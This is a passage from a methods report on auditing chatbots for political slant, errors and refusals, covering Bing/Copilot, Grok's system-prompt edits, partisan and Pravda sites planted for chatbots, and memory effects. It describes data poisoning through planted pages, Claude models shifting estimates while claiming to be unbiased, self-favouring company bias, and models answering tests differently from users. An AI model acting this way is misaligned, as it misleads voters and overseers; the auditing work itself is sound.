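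AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) describes a test of Microsoft's Bing Chat, now Copilot, before the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. The two groups wrote 3,515 prompts, but Microsoft's checks for automated visitors interrupted the collection so often that they used only 867. Between 21 August and 2 October 2023, they collected 5,759 answers and coded 1,374 of them. They found factual errors in 31 percent of the coded answers, evasions in 39 percent and accurate information in 30 percent. The coders also marked 103 answers as politically imbalanced, but the label didn't record which party benefited.

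The researchers asked some of the questions every day, and the answers didn't improve as the elections approached and more information became available. On 21 August, when asked in German who was running in Hesse, Bing Chat named two outdated candidates. It named the right candidates on 24 August, then gave different outdated names a week later. It was right in about a fifth of 13 attempts, and a test run only on 24 August would have missed the errors.

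In early October, the researchers sent Microsoft six prompts that had produced bad answers, and Microsoft said it had corrected some of them. About a month later, the researchers repeated the six prompts and added 14 that Microsoft hadn't seen. Bing Chat now reported polls more accurately and gave a correct account of the antisemitic leaflet that Hubert Aiwanger, Bavaria's deputy prime minister, had allegedly distributed at school. It had previously recommended extremist channels on the messaging service Telegram, but now it declined to answer that question, and it did so in English although the prompt was in German. It also refused to answer a new question about Aiwanger, still assigned Swiss candidates to the wrong cantons, and invented a corruption story about a politician in two of three attempts.

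The unseen prompts were essential because a company can patch the examples it receives without fixing the underlying fault. But the follow-up was small and came after the elections. Bing Chat had also begun citing AlgorithmWatch's press release about the chatbot's errors, so publishing the first results had changed the material available to it.

For the 2024 rounds, AlgorithmWatch worked with CASM Technology to test Copilot, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o before the German state elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September and in Brandenburg on 22 September. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) covers the first two weeks, with 107,021 answers to 512 prompts. By the end of September, AlgorithmWatch had collected 598,717 answers to 817 prompts.

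In the three weeks between the election days, the researchers reported their findings about the first two elections to the companies, then checked whether the answers changed before Brandenburg voted. Microsoft's Copilot went from blocking about 35 percent of questions in August to about 80 percent, and AlgorithmWatch saw no comparable response from the other companies. The organisation credits its research for the improvement, which is plausible, but Microsoft might have tightened the filter before the vote anyway. The filter also remained uneven, blocking about 80 percent of questions about election procedures but as few as 2 percent of some prompts about parties or candidates. A test for slant would need to measure the blocking rate for each party.

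The error rates are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 was wrong roughly 30 percent of the time and GPT-4o roughly 14 percent, in both periods. Gemini's rate rose from 45 percent before the first elections to 60 percent before Brandenburg's, but the figures don't show whether Gemini got worse or the later questions were harder for it. Copilot made clear factual errors in 5 to 10 percent of the answers it gave, compared with 31 percent a year earlier. But the elections, questions and coding had changed, and the filter now removed many of the questions, so the drop doesn't reliably measure improvement.

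Google objected that the Gemini results came from the API, while ordinary users reach Gemini through its app or website. It could not reproduce the answers there, and said that its own tests showed Gemini blocking election questions as intended. AlgorithmWatch later agreed that Gemini in the browser was extremely effective at blocking them, so the 45 and 60 percent figures don't describe what voters saw. It still asked why the API lacked the same safeguards, since other products could be built on it. Repeated tests that use only the API can also miss changes in a product's filters. The biggest change in the whole series was in what Copilot blocked, and AlgorithmWatch could observe it because it collected those answers from the chatbot itself.

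### Jumps in the 2024 US election data

Cen and colleagues ran nearly daily waves from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They used 12 models: eight without web access, one from the search company Perplexity, and three that they equipped with Google search themselves. To compare millions of answers, they had a small language model convert each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated how far each answer was from the average answer to the same question over the whole period:

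distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the list for that day's answer and v is the average list. A distance of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 1 means they are unrelated. A lasting jump in this distance shows a model's answers changed, but it doesn't show which party gained.

Three jumps stood out. The researchers could explain the one on 2 October, which affected only GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI replacing the May version of that model with the August version. They found no clear reason for the other two, on 3 and 24 September. The 3 September jump appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro.

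When rival companies' models change on the same day, the tester should first check for a fault in the test. The researchers switched to a different Perplexity model on 3 September, at about that time, though there is no evidence that this affected the other models. They found that another jump, in the search-equipped GPT-4o in mid-October, was probably caused by their own limit of 128 tokens per answer (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). More answers were being cut off before they reached the point.

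Most of the changes in wording were slight. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that more voters would view Harris unfavourably than favourably, and called this "a net unfavorable rating". A day later, it referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". Softer wording could be a slant if it consistently helped one candidate, but one example can't show that.

The answers also fluctuated irregularly when the models had no web access and the researchers had set randomness to its minimum. Testers therefore need to know how much the scores normally vary before treating a difference between two waves as a change.

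### AI Watchman and the limits of timing

AI Watchman measures how often models refuse requests. Dai and colleagues collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on its 421 topics and asked models to repeat the text of each one. They used saved versions of the pages to keep the questions constant. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less often, so the researchers could connect the drop with a decision by the company.

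They couldn't do this for two other changes. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during negotiations over a ceasefire in Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation filter showed no such rise. OpenAI may have been testing a new policy on one model, but a model update with no political purpose could have had the same effect. Overall, about 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as a reason, which makes a political explanation less certain. However, GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of longer pages.

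The other change was the brief rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion during the Texas debate. The rate went from zero to 20 percent, but the rise came from only two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The timing is also inexact. A round of questions took about ten days, and every answer carried the date its round ended, so some answers dated 2 September could have come from late August.

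GPT-4.1 also began refusing more pages on abortion about a week after GPT-5 did, and the researchers checked this by repeating some requests 100 times each. The model explicitly refused to repeat "Abortion" 88 times and avoided the request the other 12 times. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in the regular rounds.

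Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. The repeats show that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages consistently by then, but nobody had asked 100 times in August. A model that refuses a page 75 percent of the time still complies one time in four, so complying once in an earlier test doesn't prove that its refusal rate was lower then. Repeating the test in the early waves would have shown whether the rate rose.

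### An alarm for small, lasting changes

Testers need a rule for deciding when a score has changed. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when one wave's score is far from the usual score, but a small shift can last for months without producing an extreme score. The cumulative sum, a method the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, can detect such a shift because it adds up small deviations across waves.

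For each wave, the tester calculates z, the difference between the new score and the chatbot's usual score, divided by the standard error of one wave. A running total S starts at zero, and after each wave it becomes

S = max(0, S + z − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when the total, S, exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 makes the total drift back to zero when nothing has changed, and the maximum prevents it from falling below zero. If positive scores favour Republicans, this total detects shifts toward them. A second total, with −z in place of z, detects shifts toward Democrats.

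Suppose eight waves have z values of 0.4, 1.6, 0.9, −0.2, 2.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 1.2. The total after each wave is 0, 1.1, 1.5, 0.8, 2.4, 3.2, 4.4 and 5.1. The last total triggers the alarm, although none of the waves would have looked remarkable alone.

In *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that the amount subtracted should be half the shift the tester wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. Calculations with the statistics software JMP compare the average number of waves this alarm takes with the average for a rule that reacts only when a single wave is more than three standard errors from the usual score.

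| Lasting shift, in standard errors | Cumulative sum | Single-wave rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 waves | 370 waves |
| 0.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 82 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much sooner and gives fewer false alarms, but it can still be too slow for an election. Suppose six chatbots answer 100 core questions five times in every wave, with five questions on each of 20 topics, so that each topic score is based on 25 answers. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier examples, the standard error of a topic score is 0.16 points on the seven-point scale. If a chatbot moves 0.16 points toward Alder on immigration, weekly waves will take about ten weeks to detect the shift, so a six-week campaign will end before it is detected.

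The alarm goes off much sooner if the chatbot moves by the same amount on every topic. The standard error of the overall score is only 0.036 points, so a move of 0.16 points is about 4.5 standard errors, and the total reaches about 4 after one wave and 8 after two. The tester should therefore run the alarm on each chatbot's overall score as well as on the topics.

Collecting more answers speeds up the topic alarms. With weekly waves, an alarm takes about 73 days. Quadrupling the answers per wave halves the standard error and cuts the time to about four weeks. Full-sized daily waves would cut it to about ten days but require seven times as many answers. Splitting each week's answers into seven daily waves hardly helps, because each wave is much noisier and the alarm still takes about 67 days.

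False alarms become a problem when the tester follows many scores. Testing six chatbots on 20 topics produces 120 series of scores, or 2,400 checks over 20 weekly waves. At one false alarm per 465 checks, the tester can expect about five even if no chatbot changes. Full-sized daily waves over the same period would produce about 36. Both numbers would be slightly lower in practice because every total starts at zero and takes time to build up. Before publishing, the tester should ask the chatbot the questions behind an alarm again and judge the change by the new answers.

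All of these figures assume that the tester knows the chatbot's usual score exactly. An estimate from one ordinary wave is typically wrong by about one standard error. The method can't distinguish that error from a real shift, so it would raise a false alarm after about ten waves. The four large early waves in the schedule together contain 16 times as many answers as an ordinary wave, which reduces the typical error to a quarter of a standard error. For an error of that size, the table gives 139 waves before a false alarm. The tester should still expect more than five false alarms.

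### Cheap signs that a model has changed

A full wave is expensive, but checking whether a model has changed costs almost nothing. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which shift slightly when the model changes.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints (each one provider's connection to one model) every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in reply and compared the average log probabilities over successive 24-hour periods. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single additional step of training. Checking an endpoint hourly costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods they tried.

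The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models that anyone can download and run. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they couldn't share details, and one of those added that it makes changes regularly. The method works only where an API reports log probabilities, which was true of 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers.

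A newer method, B3IT, needs only the text of the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026) look for short prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. With randomness set to its minimum, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token, but for these prompts the first token varies. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make one of the two tokens clearly more likely, and the other stops appearing. To find such prompts, the researchers sent random ones three times each and kept those that got differing replies.

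They then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these was confirmed by the public list of changes from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small model from the French company Mistral to an entirely different model. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 52 cents a year.

Neither method shows whether a change is political. A detected change could be new training that favours one party, a fix to the model's arithmetic or a different type of computer chip. A chatbot's slant can also change while the model stays the same. Rewriting the consumer product's system prompt or planting web pages for it to find may not affect the API. These checks are most useful as a trigger for an extra wave, but they also help to interpret the regular ones. If the slant shifted between two waves and the tracker recorded a change to the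 model in the same week, that change is the obvious explanation to check first.

### Periodic waves or continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers should go beyond occasional audits and question chatbots daily or weekly, on many topics, for years. They make a strong case that occasional tests miss brief changes. If GPT-5's refusals on abortion did rise for just one week, monthly tests would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Monitoring between elections would also show how often refusals jump when no relevant bill is before a legislature. Without that comparison, a jump in the week of a vote can look more meaningful than it is.

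But API tests can miss how the product behaves, however often they are run. AI Watchman has to approximate ChatGPT by combining API results from the model and the moderation filter, and these results don't show how ChatGPT uses stored information about a user.

Cost is the other difficulty. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 on less than four months of testing, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. Dai and colleagues estimate that a year of weekly AI Watchman rounds would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in API fees if each question is asked once. Asking each question 15 to 25 times, as Metaxa and Engler recommend, would raise that to roughly $170,000 to $360,000, for models from only two companies. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge the expense and propose cheaper access for researchers, public funding and shared infrastructure.

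Constant monitoring also produces many false alarms. With the cumulative sum, checking 421 topics every week for a year would produce about 47 for each model, and somebody would have to investigate them all.

A newsroom or small nonprofit covering one election will therefore learn more from waves of testing that repeat each question many times in the real product than from daily tests with few repeats. Continuous monitoring makes more sense as a shared service that saves every answer and builds a longer record than any single campaign test can. Campaign testers could use that record to decide when to run an extra wave and to look into questions nobody thought to ask at the time.

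## Finding the cause of a slant

Suppose a test in October finds that a chatbot now describes Alder's plans more favourably than Brandt's, and a second round of questions confirms it. The company may have rewritten the system prompt, many partisan articles may have reached the search engine, or a new version of the model may have picked up the preference in training without anyone intending it. The slant score would be the same in each case, so to find the cause, the tester has to change one part of the chatbot or one of its inputs at a time.

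### Five causes and how to isolate them

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and tuning | Rival models, or two versions of one model, with the same instructions and search results | Versions differ in many ways at once |
| The company's instructions | The same model with and without the instruction | The tester needs the exact text |
| Search results | The same model with search on and off, or with two fixed sets of results | Without search, the model may refuse to answer |
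| Planted material | The same fixed results with and without the suspect pages | The effect of the pages doesn't reveal why someone published them |
| The user's history | The same account with memory on and off | The product may still know the user's name and location |

The Princeton researchers used the comparison in the last row to measure the effect of ChatGPT's memory. The other causes take more work.

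Training is the hardest cause to isolate because outsiders can't retrain the model, but they can check whether its answers depend on something that shouldn't matter. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, changing only the company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. An election tester could attribute the same drug-price plan to Alder in half the prompts and Brandt in the rest, then ask what it would cost. If the estimates differ consistently through the API, with search off and no system prompt, training is the most likely cause.

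The chatbot's own explanation of why it favoured Alder is much weaker evidence. In another of the team's tests, the user promised to donate to a good cause if the model's estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes fell on a particular side of a threshold. Claude models often adjusted their estimates until they would trigger the donation, while stating in their reasoning that the estimates were unbiased. These tests did not involve political parties, but a chatbot's explanation of its political answers could be just as unreliable.

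Turning off a chatbot's web search can make it refuse to answer, so the test may not show whether search caused the slant. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), Grok refused to choose a candidate in 27 of 30 cases when Convovo turned off its web access. This shows that whether Grok chose a candidate depended on search, but not which party it would have favored without search.

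Swapping the search results between two chatbots is more informative. Suppose chatbot X's average slant is −0.6 (toward Alder) and chatbot Y's is +0.1 (toward Brandt). The tester saves the pages each chatbot found, then gives both sets to both models through the API.

| | Pages found by X | Pages found by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Model Y | −0.3 | +0.1 |

Replacing X's pages with Y's moves either model 0.4 points toward Brandt. Replacing model X with model Y moves the score 0.3 points with either set of pages. Search therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7-point gap and the models for the other 0.3. Real results are rarely this simple, and if changing the pages moved one model more than the other, there would be no single correct way to divide the gap.

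Convovo's data suggest such a swap would be worthwhile. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent. The results also included the social network X in 41 percent of answers, as well as nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. These sources may explain why Grok chose Republicans. But models usually write their own search queries, so a preference learned in training could also have led Grok to these sources.

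Comparing a chatbot's answers before and after an update requires a control, because the news changes too. If X moves 0.4 points toward Brandt in the week of an update and its rivals move 0.1 points on average, about 0.3 points of X's shift need an explanation specific to X.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

The best-documented cases of instructions changing a chatbot's political answers involve Grok, partly because its developer, xAI, has often let outsiders read its system prompt.

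In February 2025, users of X noticed a new line in the prompt for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said the company had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had not asked for approval and said Musk was not involved. Outsiders could verify the instruction but not his account of who was responsible.

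The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that in May a staff member acting alone added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok then raised the subject in public replies, even to unrelated questions. xAI again called the change unauthorised. It promised to publish its system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without approval.

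The changes in July affected many more political answers. New instructions told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Users complained that the answers had moved right. One said Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new instructions.

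Grok also praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and, The Decoder reports, blamed an outdated instruction rather than the language model. The company withdrew the line about political incorrectness, but on 15 July it brought back a prompt containing similar permission. An accident is unlikely to explain this second prompt, though it might explain why the line first appeared.

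*The New York Times* later tested the instructions. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, adding the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt but named the left under the July one. The reporters also tested a version for businesses that runs without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. These comparisons are strong evidence that the instructions caused much of the change in Grok's answers.

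The overall direction is less clear. FlowingData (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that by 11 July the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. If 23 answers moved right and 14 moved left, for example, coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven almost one time in five. The difference between topics is harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that xAI could easily change Grok's political answers but had limited control over the direction of the change.

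A published system prompt doesn't reveal every cause. In the same month, outsiders found that Grok 4 searched X for Musk's opinions on controversial subjects before answering. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI said the model took "What do you think?" to mean that it should align with xAI or Musk. The company added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's own independent analysis. Willison (2025), who had written about the searches, recorded another instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. Outsiders could follow these corrections because xAI published them, but it did not do this for every product. Willison also describes a conversation in which another version, Grok 4 Heavy, would not show its system prompt.

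The evidence from 2026 is more ambiguous. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3, tested in February, with Grok 4.3, tested in July, on questions about abortion from users with different political identities. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the opening question and the first follow-up pressing it for a view. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives. The paper concludes that outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended the change or caused it accidentally through other training decisions.

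Begeek also reports that Convovo found extra, normally hidden instructions in some of its Grok requests. These could have affected which candidates Grok chose, but they may not have concerned politics, or could even have made Grok more neutral. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 system prompt that allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a partisan response. A similar instruction could explain why the Grok app refused Convovo's question although the API answered it. To check, a tester would have to send the question through the API with and without that instruction.

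### Partisan sites that look like local news

Outsiders without access to a chatbot's instructions can still influence it by publishing pages for it to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined partisan sites that resemble local newspapers in an audit its analysts published in *Politico* on 25 September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that seven chatbots gave 168 answers to election prompts involving twelve of these sites, six on the left and six on the right. At least one such site appeared among the sources in 48.2 percent of the answers. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan, and in 7.7 percent the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

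ChatGPT cited these sites most often (71 percent of answers), followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54 percent each), Claude (50), Gemini (42), Meta AI (38) and Grok (29). Each percentage is based on only 24 answers, so the margin of error is about 20 points and most of the ranking could be due to chance. Because the prompts involved particular sites, the overall figure doesn't show how often voters see such sources in ordinary use.

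Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap may not reflect a preference for left-wing sources. If those networks had produced three times as many relevant articles as the right-leaning ones, a chatbot that picked articles at random would have cited them about three times as often. A test using a fixed set of articles, half from each side, could separate the effect of volume from any preference in the chatbot.

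Finding out who owns a site is easier than finding out whether the owner meant to influence chatbots. In Alaska, which had a close Senate race, American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Alaska Independent registered its website on 30 May. Both publishers may have written mainly for people, in which case the chatbots' citations were a by-product. A tester would need evidence that the publishers wanted chatbots to use the articles, such as a contract or pages designed for automated visitors, before calling this manipulation of chatbots.

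The missing disclosures are a fault in the chatbots, whatever the publishers intended. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. An independent tester could check the result by recording each cited site, its owner and any description the chatbot gave of the site.

### The Pravda network

The dispute over the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, centers on whether it is meant to reach chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported NewsGuard's claim that the network aimed to influence chatbots' answers more than to persuade readers directly. Flooding the web with false claims in the hope that they will enter a model's training data or search results is often called LLM grooming. In NewsGuard's test,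 chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. Lawfare has similarly warned that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media, often mainly to infect AI models.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested another explanation, that chatbots cite these sites when reliable sources have written little about a subject. Researchers call such a gap a data void. On 22 April 2025, they entered 13 prompts by hand into the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers.

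Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) referred to a Pravda site, almost all of them from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, though about a third presented it as one of several conflicting reports.

The best evidence of the cause is which prompts produced these references. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report and accounted for 14 references. Five more were about obscure details that closely matched Pravda stories, and the other 20 references concerned biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The remaining three prompts covered well-known claims that major news organisations had already debunked. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced references across all kinds of prompt, whereas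 a shortage of reliable coverage would produce them mainly on obscure subjects.

They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. These choices could explain much of the difference between 33 and 5 percent, although the two tests also covered different chatbots on different dates.

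The study is good evidence against widespread success by the Pravda network, but weaker evidence against deliberate planting. Someone could create a data void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has any reason to cover, then fill it with their own articles. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely here, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk without concentrating on neglected subjects. However, this publishing pattern can only suggest what the network's strategy is. The test was also small, used only English prompts and took place on one day.

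Thin coverage and planted pages can both contribute to the same false answer. A tester can separate their effects by saving the search results, then asking the question again with the Pravda pages removed. If the false claim disappears, it depended on those pages. The tester can then restore them and add a reliable article to see whether better coverage prevents the error. The tester would need to ask the question with search turned off to find out whether Pravda material has also affected the model's training.

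### The TRACE experiment

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) kept the search results fixed to isolate the effect of the user's history. Hagar built a test environment called TRACE on Pi, an open-source harness. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. The researcher can change any of these parts, and TRACE records everything the model receives and does.

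The experiment's five questions about the 2026 midterms concerned the consequences of the election, the risk of fraud, how voters could stay informed, recent stories about the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, and which party would win the Senate. For each question, Hagar prepared ten search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. The models received a title, web address and short excerpt for each result and could open a saved copy of the page.

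Just before the question, TRACE inserted either nothing or one of nine short memories in a message hidden from the user. Eight described the user as a Republican, a Democrat, a college professor, a real estate broker, someone who liked a particular left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning publisher, or someone who distrusted the mainstream media. The ninth mentioned only a houseplant on the user's desk and served as a placebo, in case any memory at all affected the answers.

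Hagar tested three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5). Each answered every question ten times under all ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials. The order of the search results varied between repeats, but for every answer a model gave with a memory, it gave a matching answer without one, with the results in the same order.

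To measure political balance, Hagar took the first three articles an answer cited, subtracted the number of left-leaning ones from the number of right-leaning ones, and divided by the number of articles. Scores range from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning). The table gives the average changes compared with no memory.

| Memory about the user | What Hagar measured | Change | 95% confidence interval |
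|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Republican | Balance of first three citations | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
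| Democrat | Balance of first three citations | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Balance of first three citations | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | False or conspiratorial article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

Stating a preferred publisher had by far the largest effect, but the effect differed between the GPT and Claude models. Without a memory, the GPT models cited about three of the ten sources, so the preference often decided whether a publisher appeared at all. GPT-6 Luna put the preferred right-leaning publisher among its first three citations in 58 percent of answers, up from 8 percent. The Claude models already cited six or seven sources and mostly moved the preferred one nearer the top.

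The Republican memory had an effect equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of the answers. All six models moved right on average, but when Hagar tested each model separately, the change was statistically significant only for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The Democratic memory had a smaller effect, which wasn't significant compared with no memory. Hagar suggests that the models had less room to move left, a problem that also complicates Törnberg and Schimmel's results. Neither occupation had a significant effect.

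Even without any memory, all six models leaned left in their first three citations, with scores from −0.10 for Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Each question had equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning search results, so a shortage of right-leaning results can't explain this. The models might have preferred left-leaning publishers, or the left-leaning articles might have answered the questions better. Putting different publishers' names on the same articles would help distinguish these explanations.

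The rise in citations of false or conspiratorial articles came mostly from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited them in 54 percent of answers with the media-distrust memory and 24 percent without it. The other two Claude models showed no significant change, and the OpenAI models never cited these articles. Without Opus 5.5, the average increase falls from 6.3 points to 1.6. A model can also cite an article without endorsing it. According to the memory, the user was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, so a model may have mentioned the article because it seemed relevant.

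### What an open test environment leaves out

TRACE can show that a memory changes which sources a model cites, but not how often this happens in ChatGPT or Claude. These products have their own instructions, search systems and ways of deciding what to remember. ChatGPT might never store a user's favourite publisher, might not retrieve that memory for an election question, or might not find any articles by that publisher.

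The Princeton field audit found no substantial change in ChatGPT's sources when memory was on. This is consistent with Hagar's results, because a real user's history may contain hundreds of details and no clear preference for a news source. Hagar placed a single relevant sentence directly before the question, which probably made it unusually influential. Long, inconsistent histories could have smaller or different effects.

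Researchers also can't use an open environment to discover a company's secret instructions, because they write the instructions used in the test. It is most useful for finding effects that testers should then look for in the product. After seeing Hagar's results, for example, a tester could ask volunteers to add a publisher preference to their ChatGPT memory and compare the sources with memory on and off.

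### From a tilt to a deliberate act

The table lists claims about slant from easiest to hardest to prove, starting with claims about a chatbot's answers and ending with claims about the people responsible for those answers.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These answers tilt | A slant score with a stated baseline, reliable scoring and a margin of error that excludes zero |
| Voters receive tilted answers | The same result in the consumer product, in more than one wave |
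| A particular part of the chatbot causes the tilt | A comparison that changes only that part |
| Somebody changed that part | A dated system prompt, a list of changes or an admission |
| That person meant to tilt the answers | An explicit instruction, messages about its purpose, or testimony |
| The company did this on purpose | Evidence that people with authority ordered the change, or kept it because of the tilt |

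A slant that comes from ordinary news coverage may not support any claim beyond the third, because nobody changed the chatbot to produce it. A deliberate act by a single employee can support the fifth claim but not the sixth.

The changes to Grok in July 2025 are a useful test because outsiders had both the instructions and measurements of their effect. The *Times* results suggest that many answers moved right, particularly on the economy, though others moved left. The evidence about what voters received is weaker, because the reporters recreated the earlier versions through the API and the public posts that users complained about were only examples. The comparison of dated prompts is strong evidence that the instructions changed the answers. Someone at xAI almost certainly changed the instructions, since the company published the text.

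The evidence about intention is substantial but indirect. After a user complained in June that Grok was too progressive, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In July, he said work was under way to make Grok less "woke". These statements show that Musk, the company's owner, wanted different political answers, but he could have believed the changes would remove a left-wing slant without creating a right-wing one. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it was also unclear whether Musk was behind the changes to the prompt.

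xAI's decision to restore permission for politically incorrect answers makes an unauthorised change by one employee an unlikely explanation for the whole episode. A tester could therefore reasonably publish that xAI knowingly changed Grok's instructions and that the changes moved many of its political answers to the right. To claim that the company did so to help Republicans, the tester would need internal messages or testimony from someone involved in the decision.

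## Keeping the test from being gamed

The tester has assumed so far that a chatbot answers test questions the way it answers voters. If it answers test questions better, the results will make the product look better than it is. A company can cause this without changing anything for most users. If it learns that a tester asks about Alder's and Brandt's drug plans, it can correct that one answer. It can also train the model on the tester's published questions, or give better answers to accounts that look like a tester's. The model may also recognise a test and answer more carefully, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

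### Correcting only the published examples

The best-documented recent case involves the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. In January 2026, *The Guardian* told Google that the summaries gave ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed the summaries for the phrases the newspaper had flagged, but not for health searches as a whole. Reworded searches such as "lft reference range" still produced summaries, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. Several hours after *The Guardian* reported this, none of the reworded searches produced a summary.

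Google would not comment on individual removals, but said it acts when its AI summaries lack context or fall short of its policies (IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*). Outsiders could not tell whether Google had fixed the underlying fault or only removed a few more phrases. They had the same doubt about Microsoft's partial fixes to Bing Chat until AlgorithmWatch tested it with questions Microsoft hadn't seen.

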